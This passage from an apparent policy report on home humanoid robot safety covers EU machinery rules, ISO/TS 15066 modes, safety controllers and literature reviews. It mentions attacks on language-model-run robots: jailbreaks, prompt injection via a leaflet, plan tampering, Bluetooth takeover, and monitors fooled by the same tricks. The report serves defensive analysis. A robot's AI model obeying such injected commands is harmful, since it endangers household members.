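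No provision directly covers who may give a home robot orders. The nearest one applies to machines with several operating modes that need different safeguards. It lets makers restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator instead of fitting a lockable switch. This would suit a maintenance mode well, but makers don't have to do it for household orders, and no provision prevents a guest from counting as an operator.

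A stricter rule would also have to fit privacy law. Ingold notes that Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A robot that learned visitors' voices to refuse their commands might need written consent from each of them. It would be simpler to register only the household's voices and treat all others as unknown, though the robot would still have to listen to a stranger long enough to determine that the voice isn't registered.

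So for these events the EU probably needs a standard with a test method, a pass mark and a default rule on who may order what, rather than another law. The European Commission can also require outside checks by adding a category of machine to the list that needs them. The category must present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Language-controlled home robots seem to meet both of these further conditions. Showing a serious risk would be harder, because the Commission must consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and there is very little for home humanoids.

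The AI requirements due in machinery law by August 2028 won't apply to an ordinary planner, because it isn't high-risk AI. They would otherwise suit the model update very well, since Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents among the duties they must reflect.

### What the safety controller would and wouldn't stop

Whom the robot obeys probably matters little for collisions if a separate, certified controller keeps every movement slow and gentle. An intruder who takes over the main computer through Bluetooth still can't exceed the limits that this controller stores and enforces, and a worse language model can't make the robot hit any harder.

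The bread knife is a different kind of case. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review from the University of Szeged in Hungary, lists the four ways in which robots work safely near people under the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Here is how each would handle the guest's order:

- **Monitored stop:** the robot stands still while the child is close, and the child takes the knife from a motionless hand.
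- **Hand guiding:** the robot moves only as a person leads it by the arm, so this mode wouldn't normally apply to an errand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows down and stops as the distance shrinks. The child walks the last step.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch the child, but only gently.

In the first and third cases, the controller works perfectly, but the child grips or swings the knife afterwards and is cut by the force of their own hand. The fourth case also carries the danger described earlier, that a force harmless from a blunt gripper can cut when applied through a blade.

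Better force sensors wouldn't change this. Ingold reports that the sensors in Figure's humanoid detect forces as small as three grams, but the robot's force doesn't cause the injury here. The regulation's rule on sharp edges doesn't help either, because it applies to accessible parts of the machine, not to things the machine picks up.

In *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (Robotics Center, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the core problem in homes is how people react to the robot and how it then reacts to them, rather than avoiding collisions. A child who would never climb up to the knife block may well take a knife that somebody holds out.

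Many household harms are slow and gentle in this way. A robot could give someone a second dose of pills, leave a pan of hot oil at the edge of a table, open the front door to a stranger or put a toy down on the stairs. None of these actions would break a limit on speed, force or distance.

The controller can do more if a rule about objects is rewritten as a rule about places. It can't recognise a knife, but it can keep the robot's hands out of the space around the knife block and the hob. This works whoever is speaking and whichever model is running, and it fits the regulation's preference for designing hazards out. However, the robot then can't cook, and the rule gives no protection from a knife left on the table.

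The controller therefore helps most in the Bluetooth row of the table, where the rules were already strongest, and much less with the visitor and the leaflet. It is still worth having, because a humanoid is much safer if it can't hit anyone hard, even when it does other things wrong.

### What published reviews say about the gaps

The Szeged review is the broadest of its kind. It searched three scientific databases, most recently on 8 October 2025, and found 3,973 records. Removing duplicates and filtering by year, language and peer review left 1,212. Screening titles, abstracts and then full texts left 121 studies published since 2021, 50 of them from 2025.

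Most of the 121 studies deal with physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards. The review concludes that standards lag well behind the technology. It finds that the main standards suit well-structured, predefined tasks and are hard to apply to robots that learn and act in unpredictable surroundings, which agrees with the many "partly covered" marks in the table. The review also cites an earlier survey of experiments in which people and robots worked together. More than half of those studies referred to no safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures. Researchers who don't use the existing standards are unlikely to notice what is missing from them.

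The agreement is weaker on language input. The review lists deceiving a robot and abusing its trust among the threats to social robots, which would fit the leaflet and perhaps the guest. But its discussion of command validation covers hijacked sessions and altered updates, not who is speaking.

It also says that the AI Act's high-risk duties will probably apply to many AI components in humanoids, but that is out of date for machinery since the 2026 amendment.

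The review covers only work in English and does not grade the quality of the studies. Companies also keep much of their safety research private, according to the review. A maker may therefore have a good test for spoken commands that is unknown outside the company, but a private test can't serve as a common pass mark.

Gong and colleagues looked more closely at robots run by large AI models. They started with 290 candidate papers, kept 118 after reading them in full and classified 96, with the last update in June 2026. They found no shared benchmark or standard metrics, and results were so hard to compare that they often had to grade attacks and defences as high, medium or low instead of using numbers. Few studies of defences measured how much the defence interfered with the robot's normal work, which would matter to an owner whose robot keeps stopping.

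This strongly supports the complaint about the missing test method. Gong and colleagues propose testing at four levels: what the model replies, what it plans, what happens in simulation and what a real robot does. They also report that the records needed after an accident, including the history of model updates, are often incomplete or inaccessible, which matches the weakness in the table's last row.

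They also warn that the same tricks may work on a language model that supervises another, and recommend monitors that fail in different ways. A conventional safety controller fails differently from a language model, but it can't assess most of the orders in question.

Huang and colleagues explain why a test would be difficult to design. An action's safety depends on the situation. For example, "move forward" is harmless in an open space but disastrous near a cliff. They also describe research in which two ordinary ways of asking for the same red ball could make a robot behave differently. A fair test would therefore have to vary the command, the wording and the situation. Testing 50 commands, each with ten wordings in ten situations, would take 5,000 trials, and the maker would have to repeat them after each model update. In practice, most would have to run in simulation, and Gong and colleagues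 caution that it is unclear how well simulated results carry over to real robots.

The two reviews of AI-run robots draw on several of the same experiments, including BadRobot and POEX, so they are not fully independent evidence. Like the standards, they also leave out the case of a guest who politely asks for the bread knife. This request fits none of the language attacks that Gong and colleagues classify, which are jailbreaks, subtle rewording, prompt injection and tampering with the robot's internal plan.
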